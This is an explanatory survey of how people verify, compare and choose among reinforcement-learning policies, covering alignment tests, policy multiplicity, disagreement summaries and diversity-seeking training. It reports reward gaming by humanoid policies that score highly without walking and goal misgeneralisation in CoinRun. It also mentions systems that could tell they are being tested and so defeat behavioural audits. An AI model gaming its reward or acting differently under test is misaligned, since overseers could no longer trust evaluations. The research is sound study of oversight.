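Most people who test an agent want to know whether it is acceptable and don't care which acceptable policy it follows. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) looks for the shortest test that can determine whether an agent is acceptable. It compares this to a driving test, since the same few questions should work for any agent.

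A policy is ε-*value aligned* with a person if, in every state, its expected future return under that person's reward is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0, the policy must be optimal. Value alignment is stricter than competence because it uses the reward the person has in mind, which may differ from the one the designer wrote down, and because it covers every state, including those the policy never reaches from the usual start.

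The exact test applies when the tester knows both the human's reward and the agent's. It assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, such as "reached the goal" or "stepped in water", and that the agent only takes actions that are best under its own reward. It works like this:

1. Compute an optimal policy for the human's reward.
2. In each state, pair every action that is optimal for the human with every action that isn't.
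3. For both actions in a pair, compute the discounted total of each feature that would result from taking the action once and following the human's optimal policy from then on. Subtract the totals for the worse action from those for the better one.
4. Multiply these differences by the agent's weights and add them up. The agent passes if the sum is above zero for every pair.

An agent that passes ranks every optimal action above every suboptimal one, so any policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the human. The sums must be strictly positive because otherwise an agent with zero reward everywhere would pass, and such an agent might do anything. Many of the inequalities follow from others, and a linear program can find and remove the redundant ones. In the vase grid, the two that remain require the agent's weight on arriving to be positive and its weight on entering the vase's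 cell to be negative. The sizes of the weights don't matter there, because every other cell has a shortest route that avoids the vase.

The test never passes a misaligned agent that meets the assumptions, but it can fail an aligned one. This can happen if the human considers two actions equally good and the agent ranks a bad action between them. The agent would still behave well, because it would always choose whichever of the two good actions it ranks higher.

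If the tester can't read the agent's reward weights, they can calculate them by asking for the agent's reward in at most k suitable states, where k is the number of features. The tester can also use preference queries, which ask the agent which of two trajectories it prefers. In a small gridworld with an island surrounded by water, Brown and colleagues needed two such queries. One checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and the other checks that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

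This test needs two questions instead of the 57 needed for the rooms because it assumes that an agent's whole policy follows from a few weights. An answer about one place then reveals something about the agent's behaviour everywhere. These weights can't describe a policy that acts unusually in a single room unless the reward has a separate feature for that room. With 64 such features, the tester would again need about 64 reward queries. The short test therefore works to the extent that the features capture everything the agent's reward might depend on.

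### Tests that rely on actions or on human answers

The test is weaker if the tester can only watch the agent's actions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. Their counterexample is an agent that acts at random, since it may happen to choose an optimal action every time someone looks. If half the available actions in a state are optimal, an audit that observes ten actions there will see only optimal ones about once in 1,000 audits.

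The tester can still choose the states sensibly. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of doing so on random gridworlds, and counted an agent as passing if it chose an optimal action in each of the states:

- *Critical states*, where the best action is much better than the average one. This needed the most questions, many of them redundant, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward stayed equally simple.
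- States along the trajectories that would best teach someone the human's reward. This was almost perfectly accurate and took fewer questions than the critical states.
- States that belong to the non-redundant inequalities of the exact test. This took the fewest questions of the three but let through more misaligned agents than the teaching trajectories did.

The exact tests passed no misaligned agents. All of these methods require someone to write down the human's reward, which is usually the hard part. For a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues therefore built the test from a person's answers to preference queries. An algorithm collected the answers and used them to estimate the person's reward. It then removed redundant questions and those whose two options differed too little in estimated value. The remaining questions became the test for the agent.

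With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these had only six questions, selected from 100. More than 50 answers from the simulated person brought little further improvement. Brown and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much larger pool of questions of the same type, so 100% accuracy means only that the short test predicted the result of a long one, and neither test involved watching the agents drive.

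With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the best result was 72% on a set of agents chosen so that roughly half were aligned. They labeled an agent as aligned if one optimal trajectory seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified", since an agent that drives well on one trajectory may behave badly in states it rarely reaches. The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work with ordinary users, and it could be too high or too low.

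*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the Seldonian framework, which can check a policy without estimating the person's reward. The user only has to say what the policy must not do, and an algorithm uses independent data to limit the probability that the chosen policy violates these constraints. The framework would presumably have trouble with the 64 rooms, because data that rarely includes a given room provides little evidence about what happens there.

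### One test for many environments

An agent that passes in one environment may fail in another, as the agent trained on CoinRun did when the coin was moved. Brown and colleagues prove that, in theory, two specially built environments are enough to verify alignment in every environment with the same states and the same human reward, even if their actions and transitions differ.

The tester rescales the human's reward so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best state 1. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose the human's reward for a state is 0.6 and the tester accepts an error of 0.05. The agent should stay in an environment where p = 0.55 and gamble in one where p = 0.65. An agent that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If it passes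 in every state, its reward is close to the human's everywhere, which limits how much return it can lose in any environment. With an error of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, it loses at most 1 when the highest possible return is 10.

The number two is somewhat misleading, because the tester has to see the agent's whole policy in both environments, which takes about 2,000 answers if there are 1,000 states. The tester must also be able to build such environments, and the proof assumes that the agent maximises the same reward in them as it will later. An agent like the one in CoinRun, whose actor and critic had learned different things, might not be maximising any single reward.

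### Policies that act alike and differ inside

The *Rashomon effect* occurs when several models perform equally well but work differently. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Leo Breiman introduced the term into machine learning in 2001, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, by Gross, Betten and Spieker, uses a stricter definition for agents, in which the policies must be trained on the same data, behave identically and differ only internally.

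The experiment used a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A program computed an optimal policy, and 100 neural networks learned to imitate that policy. The networks differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the course of training.

Gross and colleagues compared the policies by building a complete map of each one's behaviour. Comparing success rates could not have proved that two policies behave identically, because passengers appear at random and any finite number of runs could miss a difference. Beginning at the starting state, a program looks up the policy's action, records every state that could follow and its probability, and repeats this for each new state until no new states remain. Two policies behave identically if their maps are identical. By this test, the 100 policies formed ten groups. The largest contained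 82 policies, all of which complete five jobs with certainty.

For these 82 policies, they measured how strongly a small change in each of the ten input features, such as fuel or position, affects the network's output, and ranked the features by this effect. The rankings differed between policies, with fuel second in some and the taxi's horizontal or vertical position second in others. In every ranking they print, the top feature is "done", which apparently records whether the episode is over. Such a flag can't help the taxi choose between moves while it is still driving, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a feature guides the policy's decisions.

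They then took five policies with different rankings and raised the number of jobs. These are the chances of completing all of them, in percent:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

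Policies that no test with five jobs could tell apart had chances that ranged from 0% to 100% with seven jobs. Taking a majority vote of the five policies was better on average than picking one at random, which is the only alternative for someone who can't tell them apart. But the best single policy, policy 2, did as well as the vote with seven jobs and better with eight.

Gross and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for up to ten jobs with a "permissive" policy, which allows any action that at least one of the five would take. This means that a program searching through the allowed actions can still find an optimal policy among them, not that an agent drives well. Limiting the search to these actions reduces it from 72,064 states to 6,209.

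### When an internal difference should count

The taxi study doesn't show that the feature rankings were related to how well the policies coped with extra jobs. With six jobs, the taxi enters states it could never reach before, and the policies chose different actions there. Gross and colleagues didn't use the rankings to predict which policy would cope best. An operator with the simulator could have tested this more directly by running it with six jobs.

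Internal evidence becomes more valuable when the operator can't run such a test. Repeating the old tests doesn't help, just as more CoinRun levels of the same kind could not separate the two goals. New tests might help, but Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that they can fail if a system can tell it is being tested, and that the tester then needs information beyond inputs and outputs.

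For this to help, something visible inside the system has to predict what it will do later. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small networks of the type used in language models. The networks were trained to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted either of two rules. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on data like the training data. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, most followed one rule or the other, and a few used only the first bracket.

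Li and colleagues then examined which parts of a string the networks gave weight to, using only strings like those in training. Some networks had components that picked out positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The internal pattern predicted this behaviour before anyone had looked at it, a step missing from the taxi study.

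The pattern could predict the behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues switched off some of these components, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely, so the components had been working against the rule they predicted. By contrast, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that features with a causal role in language models predicted correct answers in unfamiliar conditions better than other features did. The two groups may both be right, because Li's group predicted a general rule and Huang and Tao's group predicted whether single answers were correct. Neither method is ready for routine audits of large models, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability research.

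A reasonable rule is to count an internal difference when it has been shown to predict behaviour in situations that the agent may meet and the auditor can't test. Under this rule, the bracket networks with and without the telltale components are different for anyone who expects unusual strings. The 82 taxi policies are equivalent unless the operator might ask for a sixth job. They act differently on that job, but so far nobody has shown that the feature rankings predict how.

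Explanations are an exception because the person is asking about the policy's internal workings. If a passenger asks why the taxi turned left, one policy's ranking points to fuel and another's to position, although both policies would have made the same turn. Gross and colleagues note that such explanations are equally valid and ask which one to trust. The policies differ for this purpose even if the taxi never gets a sixth job.

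## People comparing two agents by watching them

A person who watches an agent may notice something its return leaves out. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, describes 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural.

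### Humanoids that score well without walking

The finding comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* by Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), who compared methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains policies on it, and the language model revises the reward after seeing the results. They scored the trained policies with the benchmark's reward, which the language model never saw while writing its own.

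*HumanoidBench* (2024) defines walking as keeping a forward speed close to 1 m/s without falling, and crawling as keeping that speed through a tunnel. Its reward also has terms for posture and low effort, but none for a humanlike gait.

Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips, each showing one episode of one policy. The clips came from four benchmarks, and 67 of them showed walking or crawling. The raters watched the clips in random order, without seeing which method had produced them. They used five-point scales to score completion (whether the agent did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected).

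Bhamidipaty and colleagues also checked whether the learning algorithm had just happened to find some strange policies. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both received a comparable reward. The fault therefore lies in the reward function, which rewards such behaviour whether it is learned or written by hand.

Ratings from two people who know the purpose of a study are weak evidence about people in general, and these two agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). But they hardly disagreed about the humanoids. They gave walking and crawling the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, and were highly confident in all 73 ratings.

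This near-unanimity also limits the finding. Higher reward didn't make the movement natural, but there is no sign that it made it worse, because the low-scoring humanoids looked unnatural too. The ratings also couldn't help anyone choose among the nine best policies, because all nine were rated unnatural. Unnatural success was less common across the whole study. The raters considered the task mostly or fully complete in 75 clips, and 11 of those looked clearly unnatural.

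*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) compared two humanoid policies using pairs of videos. For each of 95 tasks, 50 raters watched both policies attempt the task, without knowing which was which, and judged success and human-likeness. In the large majority of cases, they found the paper's own policy more human-like than one trained with a standard algorithm, even on tasks where they thought the paper's policy had failed. An experimenter who asks raters only which policy is better therefore can't tell whether they are judging success or human-likeness.

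### Finding the moments where two policies part

A flailing humanoid looks wrong in almost any clip, but two competent agents may act alike most of the time, so the choice of clips matters much more when comparing them.

HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, summarises one agent at a time with clips around its most important states. It calculates importance from the agent's *Q-values*, where Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s. In a version that later studies use, the importance of a state is the highest Q-value there minus the second highest. If a self-driving car's Q-values are 10 for taking its motorway exit and 4 for driving past it, the importance of that state is 6. On an open stretch where the Q-values for two lanes are 10 and 9.8, it is 0.2.

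In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) point out two problems with using such summaries to compare agents. Two good drivers may both find the exit most important and both take it, so their videos look the same even if they drive differently everywhere else. If the videos show different places, the viewer doesn't learn what either driver would have done in the other's situation.

Their method builds one summary for both agents:

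1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state it reaches, the program looks up which action the second agent would take. Both agents always take the action with their highest Q-value.
2. Where the two actions differ, the program records a *disagreement state* and lets the second agent play on from there for five steps.
3. It then resets the game to the disagreement state and continues with the leader until the next disagreement.
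4. After ten episodes, it scores all the disagreements and keeps the five most important ones.

The score compares where the two agents end up. Since they may value things on different scales, the program first divides each agent's Q-values by the largest absolute value among them. Let x be the state the leader reaches five steps after the disagreement, and y the state the second agent reaches. V₁ and V₂ are the leader's and the second agent's highest scaled Q-values in a state. Then

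importance = | [V₁(x) + V₂(x)] − [V₁(y) + V₂(y)] |

If the leader values x at 0.9 and y at 0.4, and the second agent values them at 0.7 and 0.6, the sums are 1.6 for x and 1.0 for y, and the importance is the difference, 0.6.

Amitai and Amir also describe a score that uses only the disagreement state. It adds up how strongly each agent prefers its own action to the other's. Its drawback is that two agents can disagree strongly and still end up in the same state a few steps later, so the disagreement has no lasting effect. Amitai and Amir used the first score in their experiment.

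Each clip covers ten states: the one where the agents disagree, the four before it and the five after it. To avoid repetition, the program drops clips that overlap too much with others and clips in which both agents pass through the same next-to-last state. The viewer gets two videos, one with each agent as the leader.

### Which frog plays better

Amitai and Amir tested the summaries on Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs. They trained three agents on the same rewards. The expert averaged 110,000 points. A second, with half as much training, averaged 50,000, and a third, which was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, averaged 55,000.

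Seventy-four people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk were randomly assigned to see either HIGHLIGHTS or disagreement summaries. Each person saw all three pairs of agents and picked the better player in each, earning 10 cents for every correct answer.

Amitai and Amir measured the benefit of their method with a statistic called the rank-biserial correlation. When every answer is either right or wrong, it equals the difference between the two groups' success rates:

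| Pair of agents | Average game scores | Gain in success rate from disagreement summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 percentage points |
| Expert and half-trained | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 percentage points |
| Limited vision and half-trained | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 percentage points |

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain of 49 points means that at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group picked the expert. That is no better than chance, even though the expert scored about twice as much as the other agents. Judging by their comments, this may be because several participants found the expert indecisive, probably after seeing a single clip in which it jumped back and forth between logs.

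People were not significantly more satisfied with the new summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS, and those who chose correctly were not significantly more confident. In an earlier check, HIGHLIGHTS had also worked well for agents that differed substantially in skill. The 2022 conference version of the paper adds a test of how well the summaries convey differences between agents, and again reports better results for the new summaries than for HIGHLIGHTS.

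Part of the gain may come from how the experiment presented the clips. Every disagreement video showed both agents, so viewers saw each agent in ten clips instead of five, and Amitai and Amir also slowed these videos down. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of clips per agent at the same speed.

The study also defined the better agent as the one with the higher average game score, so participants were judging from video what they could have read from the scores. This is useful for testing a summary, but someone choosing among agents with similar scores faces a different task. The correct answer for the third pair is also somewhat doubtful, because the two agents' averages differ by 5,000 points and each covers ten games.

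### Keeping the old policy or accepting the new one

The strongest recent study of this kind, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), had people compare an agent with its updated version. It analysed the choices of 280 people who were training an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid. They knew that a blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2, and that the agent lost 3 points for entering lava and 0.1 for every step.

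In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The system then proposed replacing the agent's policy with whichever of a small set of ready-made policies agreed with the most corrections so far. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The first group saw them on the board where they had given their corrections, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no demonstration and got every update automatically.

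A choice counted as correct if the person kept the policy with the higher average score across 18 boards. The group that saw the board with the biggest difference correctly rejected 72.7% of harmful updates, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the original board.

Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. That may be part of the reason, but the original board could also mislead people who watched it carefully. In the group without demonstrations, 74% of updates raised the score on that board, while only 65% raised the average over all 18 boards. Some updates that were harmful overall must therefore have improved the agent's performance on the original board.

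People who saw the original board were better at judging that board. When the update was helpful, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the biggest difference. The best clip to show depends on the class of environments in which the agent has to do well, and so does whether two policies are equivalent.

The people who saw the biggest difference got better agents, which averaged 9.77 points compared with 8.11 for the group without demonstrations. They were no more satisfied with what they saw than the other groups, and those who saw the original board felt better informed about the effect of their feedback.

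This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings. In one of the two tasks in *ReShap* (2026), people watch paired clips of an original policy and a more interpretable one, then say how much they trust each. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) compares the average ratings that 30 people gave to videos of two kinds of policy. *From Actions to Words* (2025) includes a stricter task, in which people must match a summary to the right agent, so their answers can be wrong.

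### Disagreements as a test of equivalence

Two policies could be considered equivalent if the search for disagreements never finds one. For deterministic policies and an exhaustive search, this means they have the same occupancy. This criterion is also transitive, unlike treating policies as equivalent because a viewer sees no difference between them or because their returns are nearly equal.

A search of ten episodes per leader can miss every disagreement between two agents. In the example with 64 rooms, any two policies disagree in two rooms, and each episode visits one room at random. Twenty episodes, ten with each leader, miss both rooms with a probability of (31/32)²⁰, or about 53%. For the coin-seeker and the end-seeker in CoinRun, more episodes on the training levels might not help, and the summary could stay empty until someone moved the coin.

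Even when the program finds a disagreement, its ranking can keep that disagreement out of the summary. In the 4×4 grid with the vase, suppose the leader goes round the vase, the second agent goes through it, and both have learned accurate values for a reward that counts only arrival. At every step after they part, they are equally far from the target, so x and y have the same value and the importance is zero. If the routes rejoin early enough, the program discards the clip. The other score is also zero, since each agent assigns both moves the same value. The vase might still appear in the summary because such a small grid produces few disagreements. In a larger game, five disagreements that each lowered one agent's score by a few points would keep it out.

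The score can fail even when the agents' values reflect the difference. Suppose two agents pursue different goals, and each values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. The two agents' values sum to 1.3 for each end state, so the importance is again zero. The score is high when the agents' combined values favour one end state, for example when one agent has made a mistake. That suits Frogger, where all three agents had learned from the same rewards. For agents that may have learned different goals, the score that adds up their preferences would be better, because opposite preferences don't cancel in it.

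Solomon and colleagues avoided these problems by choosing the most revealing board according to the reward that the participants were using. Someone who had included the vase in that reward would get clips of broken vases, but they could also compare the policies' returns under it without asking anyone to watch.

A method can also pick disagreements without using reward, either at random or by how far apart the agents' later positions are. In the grid, 96 of the 190 possible pairs of shortest routes include one that breaks the vase and one that spares it, so random choice would show the viewer the vase fairly soon. It would also show many differences that nobody minds, and the viewer would have to sort through them. The viewer can only judge differences that are visible on video, which excludes, for example, how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm.

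## Training several competent policies and choosing among them with human help

A person comparing agents can only choose from those available, and all nine of the high-scoring humanoids moved unnaturally. Training more agents the same way may not help, because the learning method can produce much the same behaviour every time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train several policies that are all competent but behave differently.

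### A bonus for being different

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) introduced SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), a method that later work often uses for comparison. The paper's motivating example is a walk through a forest. Someone who remembers several paths can still get through when the shortest one is blocked.

SMERL trains a fixed number of policies, for example five, in a single environment:

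1. Train an ordinary agent and treat the highest return it reaches as J\*.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a number z from 1 to 5. One neural network receives both the state and z, so it contains five policies.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess z from the states the agent visits.
4. If the episode's return is within ε of J\*, add a bonus to the reward in each state of the episode. Otherwise, use the ordinary reward alone.

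The bonus is

α · [log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct z, p(z) is the probability of drawing it, here 1/5, and α sets the size of the bonus. If the discriminator is certain which policy is acting, the bracket is log 5, or about 1.61. If it can do no better than guess, the bracket is zero. A policy therefore earns more by visiting states that the other four avoid, but only while it remains competent.

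When the environment changes, SMERL runs each policy there for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots that had to reach a goal or move at a set speed. They put obstacles in the way, pushed on a joint or switched off some motors. In all of these tests, SMERL was at least as robust as a single ordinary policy and as five policies trained without the bonus. Giving the bonus regardless of the return usually led to similar or worse results, though it did better on a two-legged walker with failing motors. When the changes were large, every method failed on most tests.

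The results for one robot, which had to run to a goal while a force acted on a joint, show why it helps to keep several policies. These are the returns of its five policies, where values closer to zero are better:

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
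| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,758 | −914 |

Policy 5 was the best in training but the second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3 was the worst in training but the best at forces of 500 and 700. A designer who kept only the policy with the highest training return would have missed better options in all three harder conditions.

The theory behind SMERL covers a changed environment if its best policy earns a return within ε of the best possible in the training environment and produces the same trajectories in both environments. A fallen tree blocking one of several similar paths is such a change, because the other paths are nearly as short and still work as before. With enough policies, the set should contain a good one for every such environment, but Kumar and colleagues do not say how many are enough.

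SMERL chooses a policy without human help. Its five trials are easy to run in a simulator, but the method needs a reward signal in the new environment, and someone has to accept the damage from the four worse policies. It also gives no basis for choosing between policies with equal returns, such as those that take the shortest routes in the vase grid. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL inherits any mismatch between the reward function and what people want. A person could pick a route that spares the vase, if the set includes one.

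### Who decides what counts as different

SMERL counts two policies as different if the states they visit are enough to tell which one is acting. Suppose it trains two policies on the 4×4 grid with the vase. The bonus is highest when their routes share no cell between the start and the goal, which is true of 20 pairs of shortest routes. In 12 of these pairs, one route breaks the vase and the other spares it. In the other 8, both spare it. The two routes can't both break it, because they would then share the vase's cell, so a person shown any of these pairs would find an acceptable route.

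This works because there are only 16 cells and the vase occupies one near the start. In a large house, two robots could take different routes through every room and both handle the crockery roughly. The discriminator could easily tell them apart, so training would not favor a gentler robot.

*Quality diversity* algorithms let a designer state which differences between policies matter. The designer supplies a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how a policy behaves, such as the coordinates of where a robot ends up. MAP-Elites, a widely used example, divides the possible descriptor values into cells and keeps an archive with at most one policy per cell. It makes small random changes to stored policies, runs the new policies and computes their descriptors. A new policy enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it has a higher return than the one already there. The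 archive gradually fills with the best policy found for each kind of behaviour.

Someone still has to write the descriptor, which can be as hard as writing a reward function. Unsupervised methods such as AURORA avoid this by compressing recorded behaviour into a few numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. But the largest differences in the data may not be the ones people care about.

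Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the descriptor from answers to questions about similarity. Each question presents three behaviours, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and asks whether x₂ or x₃ is more like x₁. A learned function turns each behaviour into a point z with two coordinates. If the answer is x₂, training reduces the loss

max(0, m + D(z₁,z₂) − D(z₁,z₃))

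where D is distance and m is a margin. For example, if m is 1 and z₁ is 5 units from z₂ but only 4 from z₃, the loss is 2, so training moves z₂ closer and z₃ further away. Once z₂ is nearer than z₃ by at least 1, the loss is zero and the question has no further effect. The two coordinates then serve as the descriptor for MAP-Elites.

The first policies in the search are mostly poor, and a descriptor fitted to them may miss the differences between good ones. Ding and colleagues therefore ask a quarter of the questions at the start and the rest in three later rounds, 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through the search. After each round, they sort the policies again with the updated descriptor.

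The answers depend on what the person pays attention to. In the vase grid, route A goes right twice and then up. Route B goes right, up through the vase, then right, and follows A from there. Route C goes round the other side of the vase. If asked whether B or C is more like A, one person could reasonably pick B, because A and B differ in only one cell. The owner of the vase might pick C, because A and C both leave the vase intact. If the first person answers all the questions, A and B may end up in the same cell of the archive, which has room for only one of them.

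*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), by Wang, Xue and colleagues, also learns a behaviour descriptor from human feedback and uses it with MAP-Elites.

### How well learned descriptors work

Ding and colleagues compared their method with hand-made and unsupervised descriptors on two control tasks. The first task is to find ways to put the tip of a ten-jointed arm in as many places as possible while keeping the joint angles similar. The second is to find policies that take a small robot to different parts of a maze. The hand-made descriptor is the final position of the arm's tip or of the robot.

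Each score below is the sum of the quality of the best solution in each cell, scaled so that the maximum is 100. To compare the methods fairly, Ding and colleagues sorted every method's solutions with the hand-made descriptor. The bottom row gives the best score among four unsupervised versions in each column.

| Descriptor used in the search | Arm, everything found | Arm, final archive | Maze, everything found | Maze, final archive |
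|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Learned before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Unsupervised | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

The descriptor learned during the search nearly matched the hand-made one in both tasks when every policy found along the way was counted. It was less effective for selecting which policies to keep. In the maze, its final archive scored about half as much as the hand-made descriptor's archive and no better than the best unsupervised one, although it covered slightly more of the maze. This matters for human choice because a person would normally choose from the final archive. They could instead store every policy the search produced, but would then need another way to sort through them.

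In these two tasks, a program gave the answers by checking which final positions were closer together. It gave 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The experiments therefore show how well the method recovers a descriptor that somebody could already write down, not whether it can capture a difference that people recognise but can't define. Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes by reversing some of the answers for the arm. Even with 20% reversed, their method did better than both the unsupervised versions and a descriptor learned from perfect answers before the search.

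Their third test is closer to the intended use, but it involves images instead of policies. The search looked for varied pictures matching a given description, guided by 10,000 similarity judgements from a model trained on human ones. Raters preferred the resulting sets 58.4% of the time, compared with 31.9% for sets picked by quality alone from the same number of ordinary samples. This is reasonable evidence that people's idea of similarity can guide a search, at least when they can judge similarity at a glance.

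### Human preferences during the search for skills

A learned descriptor can make the policies differ in ways that people notice, but it doesn't identify which behaviours people would reject. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) adds that information during training. It builds on *skill discovery*, in which an agent learns a range of behaviours without any task reward. Without human guidance, such an agent may learn to deliver a glass of water by carrying it on its back.

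Their method adds two rewards:

r = α · r_human + r_diversity

The diversity reward encourages each policy to move far through the state space in its own direction. The human reward is fitted to answers to preference queries about short pieces of behaviour, using Christiano and colleagues' choice model. The weight α on the human reward is 0.2 in most of the experiments, so a loss of 1 in human reward cancels a gain of 0.2 in diversity reward.

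With a weighted sum, a skill that people dislike can survive if it is unusual enough, whereas under SMERL's rule no amount of novelty can make up for falling below the margin. But SMERL needs a good estimate of the task reward to assign the bonus, and that estimate is poor when it rests on few human answers.

A simulated room with four hazardous areas shows the trade-off. Hussonnois and colleagues trained a controller to reach random goals by combining the skills that each method had learned:

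| Method | Goals reached (%) | Cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Skill discovery without preferences | 99.5 | 12.0 |
| Human-Aligned Skill Discovery | 98.5 | 6.7 |
| SMERL with a reward learned from preferences | 68.9 | 3.9 |

Human-Aligned Skill Discovery nearly halved the cost while reaching almost as many goals. The SMERL version was even safer, but its skills covered less of the room, and the controller using them missed almost a third of the goals. Someone who cares mainly about the hazards might reasonably prefer the SMERL version.

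Because users may want different balances, Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that takes α as an input, so the user can adjust the balance after training without answering more questions. This worked for values of α between those used in training but failed for values outside their range.

A program also gave the answers in these experiments. With only 40 answers, the skills were about as badly aligned as those learned without feedback. In a separate test with human answers, Hussonnois and colleagues judged 1,400 pairs themselves in an hour, which was possible because they compared still pictures of the agent's path. They fitted a reward model to these judgements before training, then used it to answer the queries during training. The resulting skills were similar to those trained with the program's answers, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to noise from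 this two-stage procedure.

An hour of work is not much, but the test was easy because the judges knew the task and the hazards would have been easy to see on a map. Judging whether a humanoid carries a glass properly would require video, and just watching 1,400 pairs of two-second clips one after the other would take over an hour and a half, not counting time to think. In tests on more complex simulated robots, the diversity reward also failed to produce a useful range of skills for three of the five robots, and the method relied mostly on the human reward for those three.

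### Learning several explanations first and asking later

A few answers can be enough to choose between candidates that already differ in the relevant way. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) shows this in supervised learning, where a program learns from correctly labelled examples. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds would both label every picture correctly, much as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level both succeed in the CoinRun training levels.

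The DivDis method trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training pictures correctly. The method also trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on new, unlabeled pictures, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

Rewarding independence between the heads works better than rewarding disagreement. Suppose the new pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of the pictures, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If training rewarded disagreement alone, the second head could reverse every answer of the first on the new pictures while still using the same feature.

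To choose a head, DivDis obtains correct labels for the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, then keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The label for one cow on sand can show which head to keep, but labeling a cow on grass doesn't help because the heads agree on it. By default, the method uses two heads and 16 labels, though in some experiments a single label was enough. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly throughout training, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two methods that used 128 labels to adjust an existing classifier.

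Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to choose without new labels. A program can highlight the part of the picture that each head relies on, and a person can check whether that part is the animal or the grass. This resembles inspecting the inside of a policy, but the person only has to distinguish between two candidates.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to reward functions. The agent first trained on the usual CoinRun levels and then explored, without any reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. An algorithm used this data to produce two hypotheses about the reward, which matched "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures, each of which scores highly under a different hypothesis. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

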